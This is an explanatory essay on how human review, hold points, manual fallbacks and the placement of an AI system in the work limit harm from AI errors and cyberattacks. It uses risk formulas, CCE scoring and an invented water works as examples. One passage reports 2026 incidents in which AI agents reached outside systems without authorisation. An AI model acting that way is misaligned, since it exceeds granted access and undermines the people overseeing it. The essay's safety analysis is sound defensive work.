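# Using Human Roles and Workflow Design to Limit the Damage of AI and Cyber Failures

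## Risk, consequence and what people can change

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works inside a power grid, a hospital or a bank can fail because it makes an error, or because someone has attacked it or the computers around it. Developers can make both kinds of failure rarer with better models and better security, but they can't rule either out. Human roles and workflow design can limit the damage when a failure happens. The organisation that runs the system chooses which steps the system performs, how much its output can affect before a person checks it, and what the people nearby do when something seems wrong. Simple examples are a clerk who must approve every large payment and a crew that still knows how to run a pumping station by hand.

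### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts commonly split risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Analysis of Alternatives for Risk Assessment Methodologies and Tools* (Nachtigal, Fruetel and colleagues, 2013), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, takes its definitions of these terms from the US Department of Homeland Security. A threat is an event, person or action that could do harm. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves something open to that harm, and a consequence is the effect of the event if it happens.

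The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses a flood to illustrate the difference between threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the flooding river, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under that much water, and the consequence is the damage to the buildings behind it. In a computer attack, the threat might be a thief with a stolen password, the vulnerability a control system that accepts the password from anywhere on the internet, and the consequence a town without water.

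Many methods then multiply the three:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

With made-up numbers, a flood that comes in one year out of a hundred, a levee with a one-in-five chance of failing under it, and $50 million of damage behind the levee give an expected loss of $100,000 a year. This arithmetic has a long record with natural hazards. The National Research Council traces it to forecasts of flooding on the Thames in the nineteenth century, and it found the Department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art. (Even mature assessments of this kind often carry an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten.)

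Analysts later applied the same product to deliberate attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a 2006 method that calculates the risk to an asset this way. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* traces the standards that govern security in the US water sector to the same method.

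### Cox's objections to the product

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that multiplying these three factors can mislead people who set priorities against terrorist attacks. One reason is that multiplying averages gives the right average only if the factors vary independently, and in security they often don't. Suppose a chemical store is full half the time and empty the other half, and the owner posts guards only when it is full. A break-in succeeds half the time, and the average stock is half a store, so the formula predicts a loss of a quarter of a full store per attempt. The real loss is zero, because break-ins succeed only when the store is empty. If the owner instead posts guards only when the store is empty, the real loss is half a full store, twice the prediction. Grading each factor as low, medium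 or high makes the problem worse because, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out, scales that coarse hide the correlation, so nobody can correct for it.

Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula don't add up across targets. For example, if two pumps back each other up, losing either one does little harm but losing both stops the supply, and adding their separate scores doesn't capture that. A manager also can't decide where to spend money from a list of scores alone, since the highest-scoring risk may be one that no affordable measure would reduce.

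Cox also called the meaning of the numbers subjective and ambiguous. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example. The analyst needs the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs. But a patient attacker waits for a day when success is nearly certain and a hasty one doesn't, so the probability depends on the attacker's patience, which is not in the formula.

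Unlike rivers, attackers also react to defences. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who learns the ranking. He skips the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. He picks the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

Another of their examples applies directly to spending to limit damage. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts deaths from either to 200,000. Preparing for both is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, because he will switch to A whenever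 it won't. It then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for preparing for B alone. A conventional analyst expects plan B and prepares only for that, which is correct when the attacker can learn little beforehand.

Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and chooses one with those replies in mind. That takes more work than filling in three numbers, and a small utility seems unlikely to do it for every pump.

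The National Research Council considered multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a choice that affects one factor feeds back on the others, but it kept the three factors as a sound way to break a risk into parts. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) had already read the multiplication sign as a Cartesian product, in which the analyst combines every threat with every weakness and every outcome to get a list of scenarios to think about. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that analysts should abandon the framework. Their case against the arithmetic, and against rankings based on it, is strong, but it gives much less reason to stop assessing threat, vulnerability and consequence separately. Multiplication also still works for equipment faults and other hazards that don't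 involve a planning adversary, where good records exist and someone has checked for correlations.

### Why consequence deserves work of its own

Computer security practitioners seem to write little about consequences. Oltramari and Kott (2018), in *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, searched a popular website for security professionals and found 34 posts, from 2005 to 2014, that described a particular risk in detail. In 78% of them, the writer described a weakness and a way to exploit it, but none of the 34 estimated the size or likelihood of the eventual harm. A description that ends when the intruder gets in leaves out the consequences. Thirty-four posts are thin evidence about a profession, however, and Oltramari and Kott conclude instead that definitions of risk should give the adversary a bigger place.

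*Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of methods for computer systems that control physical equipment, criticises approaches that treat the chance of exploiting a weakness as the chance of a successful attack. An intruder may reach a controller and still do no damage, because a valve has a mechanical limit or an operator notices an odd reading and shuts the line down.

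Those same barriers work against honest error. Suppose an AI system that prepares prescriptions puts out ten times the right dose. It may have misread the patient's record, or an intruder may have altered the record. A pharmacist who checks the dose against a weight on a paper chart catches the mistake without needing to know its cause, so one measure can limit both kinds of failure. The National Research Council made a similar point about terrorism and natural disasters. It thought nobody could sensibly merge the two risks into a single number, but was more optimistic about comparing protective measures, since one measure might reduce risks from several sources.

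The overlap matters because attacks are only part of the problem. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. Safeguards aimed only at attackers would have missed most of the other cases. The count is five years old and covers only what people chose to report, so the share could be quite different today.

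Williams and Yampolskiy also wrote that the harm AI systems do is limited by the power people put directly in their control. This is less reassuring than it was in 2021, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, had reached outside systems without authorisation. These incidents are a reason not to rely on prevention alone.

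Reducing the consequences of an attack may also reduce the threat. Brown and Cox argue that defenders should try to make attacks seem less valuable to attackers, and a plant that would lose an hour's output after a successful break-in is a less attractive target than one that would lose a month's. Honest errors, however, happen at the same rate whatever their consequences.

These are reasons to consider consequences early. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) advises organisations to decide which consequences are unacceptable before they decide whether to use AI in a critical function. Consequence-driven engineering also starts with the worst outcomes.

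### Expected loss in an automated system

Between a wrong output and its harm lies a stretch that threat, vulnerability and consequence don't show clearly. Propagation is the passage of a failure across that stretch, from a wrong output to real harm. Severity is the size of the harm once it occurs, in lives, money, hours of lost service or some other stated unit. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give each its own term:

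E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

- E[Loss] is the expected loss per decision, meaning the average over many decisions.
- F is the event that the system fails, and P(F) is its probability.
- A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1.
- H is the event that harm occurs. The vertical bar reads "given", so P(H | F, A) is the probability of harm given a failure at automation level A. This is the propagation term.
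- S is severity, and E[S | H] is its average when harm occurs.

Srivastava and Sah rate a system on how much authority it has to decide, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. They set A to the highest of the three scores, so low scores on two can't offset a high score on the third. A therefore stays high when a supervisor has full power to reject an output but no way of telling that it is wrong.

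The formula follows from three assumptions. If there is no loss without harm, the expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. If harm comes only from failures, P(H) is the probability of a failure at that level of automation times the probability that the failure then does harm. If the failure rate is also the same at every level of automation, the probability of a failure is P(F).

For an example, Srivastava and Sah take a lender with an AI system that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. All the numbers are assumptions. The system fails on 3% of applications, and a failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures go through:

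0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application

With human reviewers who catch 85% of failures, 15% go through:

0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per application

The expected monthly loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000, and the expected number of harmful decisions falls from 25.5 to 4.5. The reviewers cost $100,000 a month, so the lender's expected net saving is $950,000 a month.

The 85% catch rate is questionable because the example applies it to every failure, including those on smaller loans, although people review only approvals above $10,000. With the other numbers unchanged, however, review would still save more than it costs if it caught more than about 22% of failures. The result depends more on the severity of each failure. At $2,000 per harmful decision, the 30 monthly failures could cost at most $60,000, so a $100,000 review team would cost more than it could save.

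Srivastava and Sah also show that, if every failed output that takes effect does harm, the propagation term equals the probability that a failed output takes effect. An organisation can estimate that probability by logging wrong outputs and counting how many of them people stopped in time. It also has to find the wrong outputs that nobody stopped, but failures that nobody notices may never be logged.

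Of the three assumptions, the one about loss without harm is fairly safe because Srivastava and Sah account for the cost of human review separately. The claim that harm comes only from failures holds only if "failure" is defined broadly, since a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone.

The weak assumption is that the failure rate doesn't depend on automation. Srivastava and Sah accept that it can break, because firms may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, or because such systems handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. It can also break under attack. Someone who wants to do damage will prefer a system with no person between its output and the world, so failures become more frequent as automation rises. This is another case of Cox's correlation problem, and the remedy is to write P(F | A) instead of P(F). The product still holds,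 but the failure rate and the propagation term can no longer be addressed independently, and Srivastava and Sah regard that independence as the main value of their formula. They have also not tested the formula against incident data, and leave that to later work.

### Severity and the time it takes to stop

The severity term, E[S | H], does not include A, so the formula treats severity as fixed however much or little people oversee the system. That can't be right in general. A person who notices a bad run of automated trades after five minutes instead of 45 has not prevented harm, but the loss is smaller, as it would have been at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Srivastava and Sah partly acknowledge this in their discussion, where they write that an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them, raising severity as well as the chance of harm. They list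 the effect of automation on severity among their open questions. Writing the term as E[S | H, A] would let severity vary with A, but it would require estimating one more number.

Where damage builds up over time, a simple relation gives a first estimate of that number:

Damage = rate of damage × (time to notice + time to stop − time to harm)

The time to harm is the delay between the wrong action and the first serious damage. If noticing and stopping the action together take less time than this delay, the term in brackets is negative and the damage is zero.

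Noticing a failure sooner reduces the harm and, if staff notice soon enough, prevents it altogether. In a hypothetical cold store for medicines, stock starts to spoil two hours after the cooling stops, at a cost of $6,000 an hour. A wrong command from an AI system turns the cooling off. Staff notice after 100 minutes and need another 50 to restore it, so spoilage lasts 30 minutes and costs $3,000. An alarm that cuts the time to notice to 90 minutes saves $1,000. An alarm that cuts it to 60 minutes prevents the entire loss, because staff restore the cooling after 110 minutes, before spoilage starts.

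People may be able to change the delay itself. Thick insulation lengthens it in a cold store. In an office, a rule that payments entered one day leave the bank the next also lengthens it, and costs nothing to set up.

A more formal model supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (2017), which concerns long-running intrusions into an organisation's network, sums the losses across the network from the start of an attack to its end and proves that risk rises with the attack's duration. The proof applies to a mathematical model and includes no data on real intrusions. The constant rate of loss in the cold-store calculation is also a simplification. An intruder who spreads from machine to machine does damage faster over time, and once all the stock has spoiled, further delay adds no loss. For some actions, the link between duration and harm is no help. An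 injected overdose does its harm through a single act that nobody can undo, so only a check before the injection helps.

### What people can block and what they can shrink

Some human measures stop a wrong output from propagating into harm, and others reduce the severity of harm once it has begun. The difference is clearest around operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as industrial controllers and fire control systems. A wrong command to a pump starts moving water at once, which leaves less time for correction than a wrong entry in a spreadsheet.

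Placement is the step in the work where an AI system acts and what its output can change without human action. It affects both propagation and severity. If the system can only recommend a setting, an error has to get past the person who enters it. If the system can change settings itself, but only within a narrow band, some errors will take effect and most will be small.

A hold point is a step at which work stops until an authorised person lets it continue. It blocks propagation if that person can tell a good output from a bad one. They can often do this with an independent check, which uses information that the AI system neither produced nor could have corrupted, such as the pharmacist's paper chart. A second screen drawing on the same altered record would have shown the same wrong dose, and the pharmacist would have approved it. After an action has taken effect, an independent check can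 still reduce severity by shortening the time to notice.

A manual fallback is a practised way to keep the essential service running without the AI system. It limits how long customers or patients go without the service, though it doesn't prevent the failure itself. It also lets operators switch off a suspect system sooner, because the service can continue without it.

Risk scores tend to combine these effects. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a score for AI agents that again multiplies factors such as frequency and severity, then divides by one term, K, for the strength of all controls. K covers both controls that make attacks harder and controls that make recovery faster. This keeps the score simple and avoids counting a control twice, but it can hide the choice managers need to make between the two kinds of control.

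Suppose a firm faces one failure a year for ten years, and each could cost $1 million. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten leaves one loss of $1 million. A crew that catches none, but can take over by hand and limit each loss to $100,000, leaves ten losses that also total $1 million. If the firm can absorb at most $200,000 in any one year, it would survive with the crew but not with the reviewer.

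## Identify the outcomes that must not happen

The firm in that example could choose between a reviewer and a crew only because it knew the largest loss it could absorb in a year. Before anyone proposes a safeguard, an organisation needs to know the largest loss it could absorb from each serious failure its AI system could cause.

An invented water works that supplies one town illustrates the steps. An AI system reads the sensors and changes the dose of chlorine every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Chlorine kills germs but is harmful in large amounts. One change in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, or about 3.5 a year. The flow is 600 cubic metres an hour, and treated water takes 4 hours to reach the outlet to the town, so 2,400 cubic metres are always on the way.

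### The consequence table

The staff first list everything the AI system can change, whether or not anyone meant it to. It can change the dose, and it writes the dose record that operators read on their screens. When the staff check its account on the control network, they find that it can also set pump speeds, because the installer copied an engineer's permissions. Real utilities have similar exposures. Water Online (2025) reports that an intruder could alter chemical levels and flow, damage equipment or cause a complete shutdown.

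For each entry, the staff then name the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if the equipment and the system's access allow it, however unlikely it seems. The worst overdose is therefore the amount the dosing pump delivers at full speed, even if the system has never ordered half that much.

They then record four things about that outcome: the time to harm, its extent (how many people or how much water it affects), its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it), and its visibility (what would alert the staff if the AI system reported nothing unusual).

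| What the system can change | Worst credible outcome | Extent | Time to harm | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, upwards | Water with dangerous amounts of chlorine reaches the town | 150 cubic metres per wrong change; the whole town if the error persists | 4 hours | Staff can flush the water before the outlet, but can't undo harm to people who drink it | Fair: a strong smell, or a hand test |
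| Dose, downwards | Water with live germs reaches the town | As above | 4 hours, with illness days later | As above | Poor: the water looks and smells normal, so only a test would show it |
| Pump speed | A pressure surge bursts the main | Every home beyond the burst | Minutes | Repair takes one to three days | Good: pressure drops and a street floods |
| Dose record | Operators miss a wrong dose | As for the dose | No harm by itself | Staff can correct the record from hand tests | Poor: the screen looks normal |

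The figure of 150 cubic metres is correct only if a wrong dose lasts until the next change, 15 minutes later. A broken sensor or an intruder could produce the same wrong dose every time, and the bad water would then build up at 600 cubic metres an hour. The rate of one in 10,000 is of little use in that case, because it is based on each change being a separate event.

Correcting the dose within the 4 hours is also not enough to protect the town. If an operator notices an overdose after 3 hours and corrects it at once, 1,800 cubic metres of bad water are already on the way, and the first of it reaches the town an hour later. Restoring the cooling was enough in the cold store, but at the water works someone also has to close the outlet within 4 hours of the first wrong change. Flushing the full 2,400 cubic metres at the normal flow then takes another 4 hours, during which the works supplies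 nobody.

### Setting the threshold before the safeguards

The managers of the waterworks set two limits. Dangerously dosed water may not pass the outlet, and the town may not go without water for more than 24 hours. Both dosing errors break the first limit, and a burst main breaks the second if the repair takes more than a day. A false dose record breaks neither limit by itself, but it stays on the list because it could hide an error that breaks one.

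Identifying these outcomes before choosing safeguards matters because people who have already bought a safeguard are tempted to accept whatever it achieves. If the works had first installed an alarm that detects an overdose after five hours, an hour of bad water in the town might have seemed tolerable.

In 2023, MITRE argued for setting thresholds for unacceptable harm and suggested measuring that harm in lives lost, economic damage or the loss of essential national functions. It recommended reusing thresholds that the US government already applies to critical infrastructure. MITRE admitted that any number is "arbitrary to a certain extent" and said only that precedent provides consistency. A small utility can't easily reuse the government's thresholds, because some of them aren't published.

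The 24-hour limit at the water works is arbitrary too, since little changes between the 24th hour and the 25th. The managers could improve it by finding out how long the local hospital's water tank lasts. But even a rough limit lets them reject a safeguard that is plainly too slow. MITRE also considers rough scenarios good enough if they show whether the harm is of the same order of magnitude as the threshold. The managers don't need to model every street to see that an overdose affecting the whole town would exceed their threshold.

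### How Idaho National Laboratory ranks events

Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) is a longer procedure of the same kind, meant for organisations that expect skilled saboteurs. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began it in 2016 with $300,000. According to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, its researchers had concluded that nobody could patch every vulnerability in the energy system. CCE has four phases:

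1. **Consequence prioritisation.** A team of engineers and security specialists lists the worst events and ranks them.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** The team collects the drawings, manuals, supplier details and staff roles behind each top event. It has to guard this collection closely, because an attacker could use it as a map.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack as an adversary would, and looks for choke points that many possible routes have in common.
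4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team looks for a way to make the event impossible by digital means. Failing that, it looks for ways to detect the attack, disrupt it or recover sooner.

Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) uses "protection" for a measure that makes the event impossible and "mitigation" for any other measure. Its example is a storage tank with a computer-controlled pump. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is full, so an attacker can't overfill the tank by computer alone. Most of what people do, such as noticing an odd reading or restoring service by hand, would count as mitigation.

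*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to begin the first phase by assuming that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and can pay for engineers. The team then discusses what such an attacker could do. Next, it agrees on a boundary condition, which combines the systems under study with a level of harm, such as an outage on the transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair.

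The team lists events that would cross that boundary, drawing on past human errors, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks. It drops the events that nobody could cause by digital means, then rates the rest on six criteria. Each rating is 0 for none, 1 for low, 3 for medium or 5 for high. In the example from the electricity sector, the criteria have these weights:

- Area affected: 3
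- Duration: 3
- Attack breadth, meaning how many systems are affected and how hard that makes recovery: 3
- Confidence in the system after repair: 2
- Safety: 2
- Cost: 1

The team multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by the highest possible total, which is 70 here. Freeman and colleagues apply this to a real failure that involved no attack. A new power plant lost power and, with it, the control system. Neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency one started, and the steam turbine ran down without oil. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. With the ratings in the order of the list above, the score is:

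3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38

38 ÷ 70 = 54%

Events above a preset cut-off go to senior managers, who have to agree with the ranking and fund the remaining phases. Managers may still accept some risks for lack of money, but Idaho National Laboratory considers it worse to accept a risk without knowing about it.

However, low ratings can offset a high one in a weighted sum, which is a serious problem. An accident that kills several workers at one site but rates low on everything else scores 22 out of 70, or 31%, far below the turbine, which rated low on safety. Freeman and colleagues let an organisation raise the weight of its main concern to 3, but even with that weight for safety, the fatal accident scores 36% and the turbine still scores 52%. A separate limit for deaths solves the problem because no other rating can offset it. The water works' limit on dangerous water has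 the same effect.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) works through the ranking for an invented country that wants to sell electricity abroad. Its utilities decide that they can't tolerate a disruption of six hours or more at a critical substation. The team leaves out area, safety and cost, and scores four attacks on the rest:

| Attack | Breadth (weight 1) | Duration (weight 3) | Confidence (weight 2) | Score |
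|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the circuit breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Open the breakers and wipe servers at the control centre | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Cut communications with the substation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Secretly weaken the backup batteries, then open the breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The first and last attacks open the same breakers. The last is far worse because the batteries power the substation's controls and can take 24 hours to recharge, and because the attacker hides the weak batteries from the operators. Visibility and reversibility therefore matter a great deal here, although neither is a named criterion. The last attack is also the only one with the top duration rating, which starts at six hours. The threshold alone would have been enough to identify it, and the weights only determine the order of the other three.

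The procedure can also cover honest errors, if the team keeps every event that a wrong output could cause. WaterISAC's *'15CFAM' is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)*, written for water utilities, notes that either an attack or a failed component can cause a dangerous chemical overdose. Because the same outcome can have different causes, the water works' table has no column for the cause.

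Evidence that CCE reduces harm is thin. Oberhaus reports more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence sites. In one, the team examined thousands of miles of gas pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. That would help a company decide where to spend, but the account is the laboratory's own and includes no comparison with companies that did not use the method. Freeman and colleagues also call the process a considerable undertaking. A small water works would probably do better to fill in the table and skip the full process.

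### Why manual and procedural measures count

Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) is a broader framework from the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It has twelve principles for engineers who design physical systems, and the first is to start from consequences. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, explain that engineers who address cybersecurity at the design stage have options beyond security products, including "manual, process, or procedural controls".

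Lampe (2024), in *On the Application of Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, points out that passwords and access rules make a break-in less likely, but an intruder who gets past them can do everything the digital function can do. CIE is meant to control the consequence term of the risk formula, independently of the likelihood. A valve that only a person can turn does this, and so does a rule that someone tests the water before it leaves the works. Neither has to be digital, and an intruder on the network can't switch either off.

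Lampe accordingly asks design teams which processes, operations or administrative actions protect against the unacceptable events. Lampe also asks how digital technology controls the storage, movement and use of hazardous quantities of material or energy. Answering this second question would be a good way to start the list at any plant.

Procedures are still not the first choice. Wright and Sachs take over a ranking from workplace safety, with the most effective measures first. At the water works, it might look like this:

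1. **Elimination:** withdraw the AI system's permission to set pump speeds, which nobody needs.
2. **Substitution:** fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.
3. **Engineered control:** fit a switch that cuts the dosing pump's power when the chlorine level is too high.
4. **Administrative control:** have an operator test the water by hand on a fixed schedule.
5. **Protective equipment:** keep bottled water ready for the town.

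Wright and Sachs say policies and procedures are usually cheap but less effective than the options above them. They also warn that an engineered control such as a manual override must not depend on a digital mechanism. An emergency stop button that sends its signal through the same controller as the AI system would fail along with the controller.

Staff should therefore first design out the outcomes they can, then make people responsible for preventing the rest. For instance, a small dosing pump prevents an overdose but not an underdose. Slides on CIE from the American Public Works Association (APWA) describe a physical safeguard against burst mains, a pressure switch downstream of each pump that is wired to the pump's controller. According to the slides, utilities should name their disaster scenarios and then turn them into nuisances.

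### Examining each exchange between person and machine

Some failures begin when a person reads, misreads or ignores what the system puts on a screen. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for these failures while a system is still being designed. The analyst draws the work as a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine, and marks every point where information crosses between them. For each crossing, the analyst picks the relevant failures from a general list, adapts them to the task, and traces the causes and effects of each.

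The general list covers the machine and the person using it. For the machine, the analyst asks how often its output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. The analyst also asks whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, how the system reports its confidence, and how it handles cases near the limits of what its designers planned for. For the person, the analyst asks whether they use the output as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or neglect it.

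The worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system. When an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, the AI system recommends a place for it in the landing sequence, and the controller accepts the recommendation or makes a different plan. Larwood and colleagues took the idea from an incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and an overloaded controller missed a chance to land it sooner.

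They list three failures that can occur when the controller reads the recommendation. The sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or the controller may take too long to understand it. All three can happen even when the sequence is right. A busy controller could spend too long working out a good recommendation while a plane is short of fuel.

Larwood and colleagues then follow the case in which the controller can't understand the recommendation. At first the system just doesn't help. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at its advice, including advice that would have been useful, or start accepting it without understanding it. They trace the problem to two possible causes, unusual data near the limits of what the system was designed to handle and a sequence that flips after small changes in the input.

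The two causes need different remedies. For unusual data, the system could warn the controller, although Larwood and colleagues admit that such data may be hard to detect. For the flipping sequence, designers could make the system keep its current recommendation until another is clearly better. Training controllers, and watching for those who accept or reject nearly every recommendation, might help with the human side. Larwood and colleagues present these ideas as an illustration and don't test whether their method helps analysts find more failures.

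At the water works, the same exercise would start with the operator who reads the dose record. If the record shows the dose the AI system ordered but not the dose the pump delivered, the operator can read it correctly and still miss a jammed pump. The staff might easily overlook this gap if they asked only whether the system chooses good doses.

### How the list goes wrong

A team that lists only likely events can miss the worst outcomes. Before the turbine failure, most people would have expected at least one of the two backup oil pumps to start. At the water works, a team may focus only on the dangerous dose changes, which happen about 3.5 times a year, and leave the pressure surge, which has never happened there, off the list.

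A team that ignores likelihood could spend its whole budget on something far-fetched, so CCE brings likelihood back in the fourth phase, when the team decides what to fix first. Idaho National Laboratory suggests asking at that stage whether anyone has already used the technique and how difficult the attack would be. For honest errors, the team could consult failure records then.

Teams that consider each site separately can also overlook a failure that affects many sites at once. Freeman and colleagues describe a utility that buys the same remote controllers for all its sites to simplify its field staff's work. An attacker who corrupts all the controllers could leave more broken equipment than the staff can repair or replace. MITRE raises a similar concern about foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which many products depend, because one flaw could affect dozens of industries.

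A faulty software update could do the same without an attacker. Suppose ten towns use the same AI system to dose their water, and each plans to borrow water tankers from its neighbours in an emergency. Each plan works if one town's system fails, but if the update causes failures in all ten on the same night, no neighbour has a tanker to spare. As with the two pumps that back each other up, separate scores would not reveal this, so the table needs an extra row for the same failure everywhere at once.

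A subtler mistake is to score the model instead of the action it can take. If the supplier releases a version that makes a tenth as many errors, the dangerous changes fall from about 3.5 a year to 0.35. That is an improvement, but the consequence table stays the same because the dosing pump can still deliver the same overdose. The old model's errors would endanger nobody if it only drafted the works' newsletter. MITRE advises directing safeguards at the feature or behaviour that creates the risk. At the water works, that feature is the permission to set the dose, whichever model has it.

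## Choose where the AI system sits in the work

The managers of the water works can reduce the danger by moving the AI system to a step where it has fewer permissions. They have at least seven options, starting with no AI system at all. The table lists them roughly from least to most potential for harm.

| Placement | What a wrong output can do | What a person still sees | Benefit lost by choosing it |
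|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Nothing, though the old errors remain | Everything they saw before | All of it |
| Document search | Send an operator to an outdated procedure | The document, if they open it | Staff still do all the analysis |
| Read-only advice | Suggest a dangerous dose, which an operator may enter | The suggestion, before it takes effect | Speed, since someone must be there for every change |
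| Sorting cases for people | Put an urgent water sample at the bottom of the pile | Every sample, but some of them late | People still have to examine every sample |
| Second opinion | Lead a chemist to drop a correct finding, or raise a false alarm | Their own answer, if they reach it first | Labour, since people do the full job and then settle disagreements |
| Action within limits | Push the dose to the edge of the permitted band, and hold it there | The result, after the change | Large corrections, which may be the most urgent ones |
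| Direct control | Order anything the equipment can do | The result, if someone is watching | None of the speed, but nobody can stop a change beforehand |

The order is only rough, because a lot depends on whether the system adds a human check or removes one. If the system checks each water sample after the chemist has finished and can only flag it for a second look, a wrong output wastes some of the chemist's time. If it instead decides which samples the chemist can skip, a wrong output removes the only check on that sample.

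### Four functions to automate

Each placement in the table combines several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to separate them. They divided the work into four functions, which at the water works would be:

- **Acquiring information:** reading the chlorine and flow sensors.
- **Analysing it:** predicting how much chlorine the water will need.
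- **Choosing an action:** picking a dose.
- **Carrying it out:** changing the speed of the dosing pump.

In the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, each function can be fully manual, fully automatic, or at one of many levels in between. When choosing a dose, for instance, the system could list three options, recommend one, or apply one unless the operator objects within five minutes.

The four functions help explain how an AI system that only advises can do harm. The operator at the water works may have full authority over the dose, but if the AI system also reads the sensors and analyses the readings, everything the operator knows about the water comes from that system. When a dirty sensor reads low, the system recommends too much chlorine, and the operator sees a low reading that seems to justify it. To judge the recommendation, the operator needs an independent check, such as a hand test.

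Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. They judge a design first by its effects on people, including their workload and awareness of the situation, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. An organisation trying to limit damage should probably put reliability and consequences first for any outcome that would exceed its limits.

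It is also uncertain how well such models predict what people do. Replying to a critique, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are a useful checklist for designers, but a plant would still have to watch its own operators at work.

### Two proposals for matching oversight to risk

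Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose rating an AI system by its influence and by the consequence of the decision. Influence is the weight that people give its output relative to other evidence. Consequence is the effect of a wrong decision, judged by its severity, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. Their measure of consequence therefore includes likelihood, which the water works' table kept separate. They combine influence and consequence in a grid adapted from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, and also draw on guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

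| Influence and consequence | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| Both high | High |
| One high, the other medium | Medium-high |
| Both medium, or one high and the other low | Medium |
| One medium, the other low | Low-medium |
| Both low | Low |

For high risk, they recommend "human-in-command", in which a person keeps authority over the decision and the system only supports it. For medium to medium-high risk, they recommend "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. For low to medium risk, they accept "human-on-the-loop", in which the system acts by itself and a person supervises. In their examples, a system that recommends loans is high risk, and one that schedules patients' appointments is low-medium.

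The grid gives a quick first answer, but it has flaws. It assigns medium risk to both of the weaker forms of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić also place credit approval under human-in-the-loop in one passage and human-in-command in another. More seriously, the grid rates even the worst consequence as medium risk when the system has low influence. A dosing adviser that could endanger a whole town would be rated medium if operators gave its advice little weight, and that rating would be wrong as soon as they began to trust the advice.

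Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out four modes for infrastructure, and speed matters more in their scheme:

| Mode | Human role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and predicting maintenance |
| Human-in-the-loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions |
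| Human-in-command | Sets goals, limits and the points for escalation | Crises and recovery from disasters |

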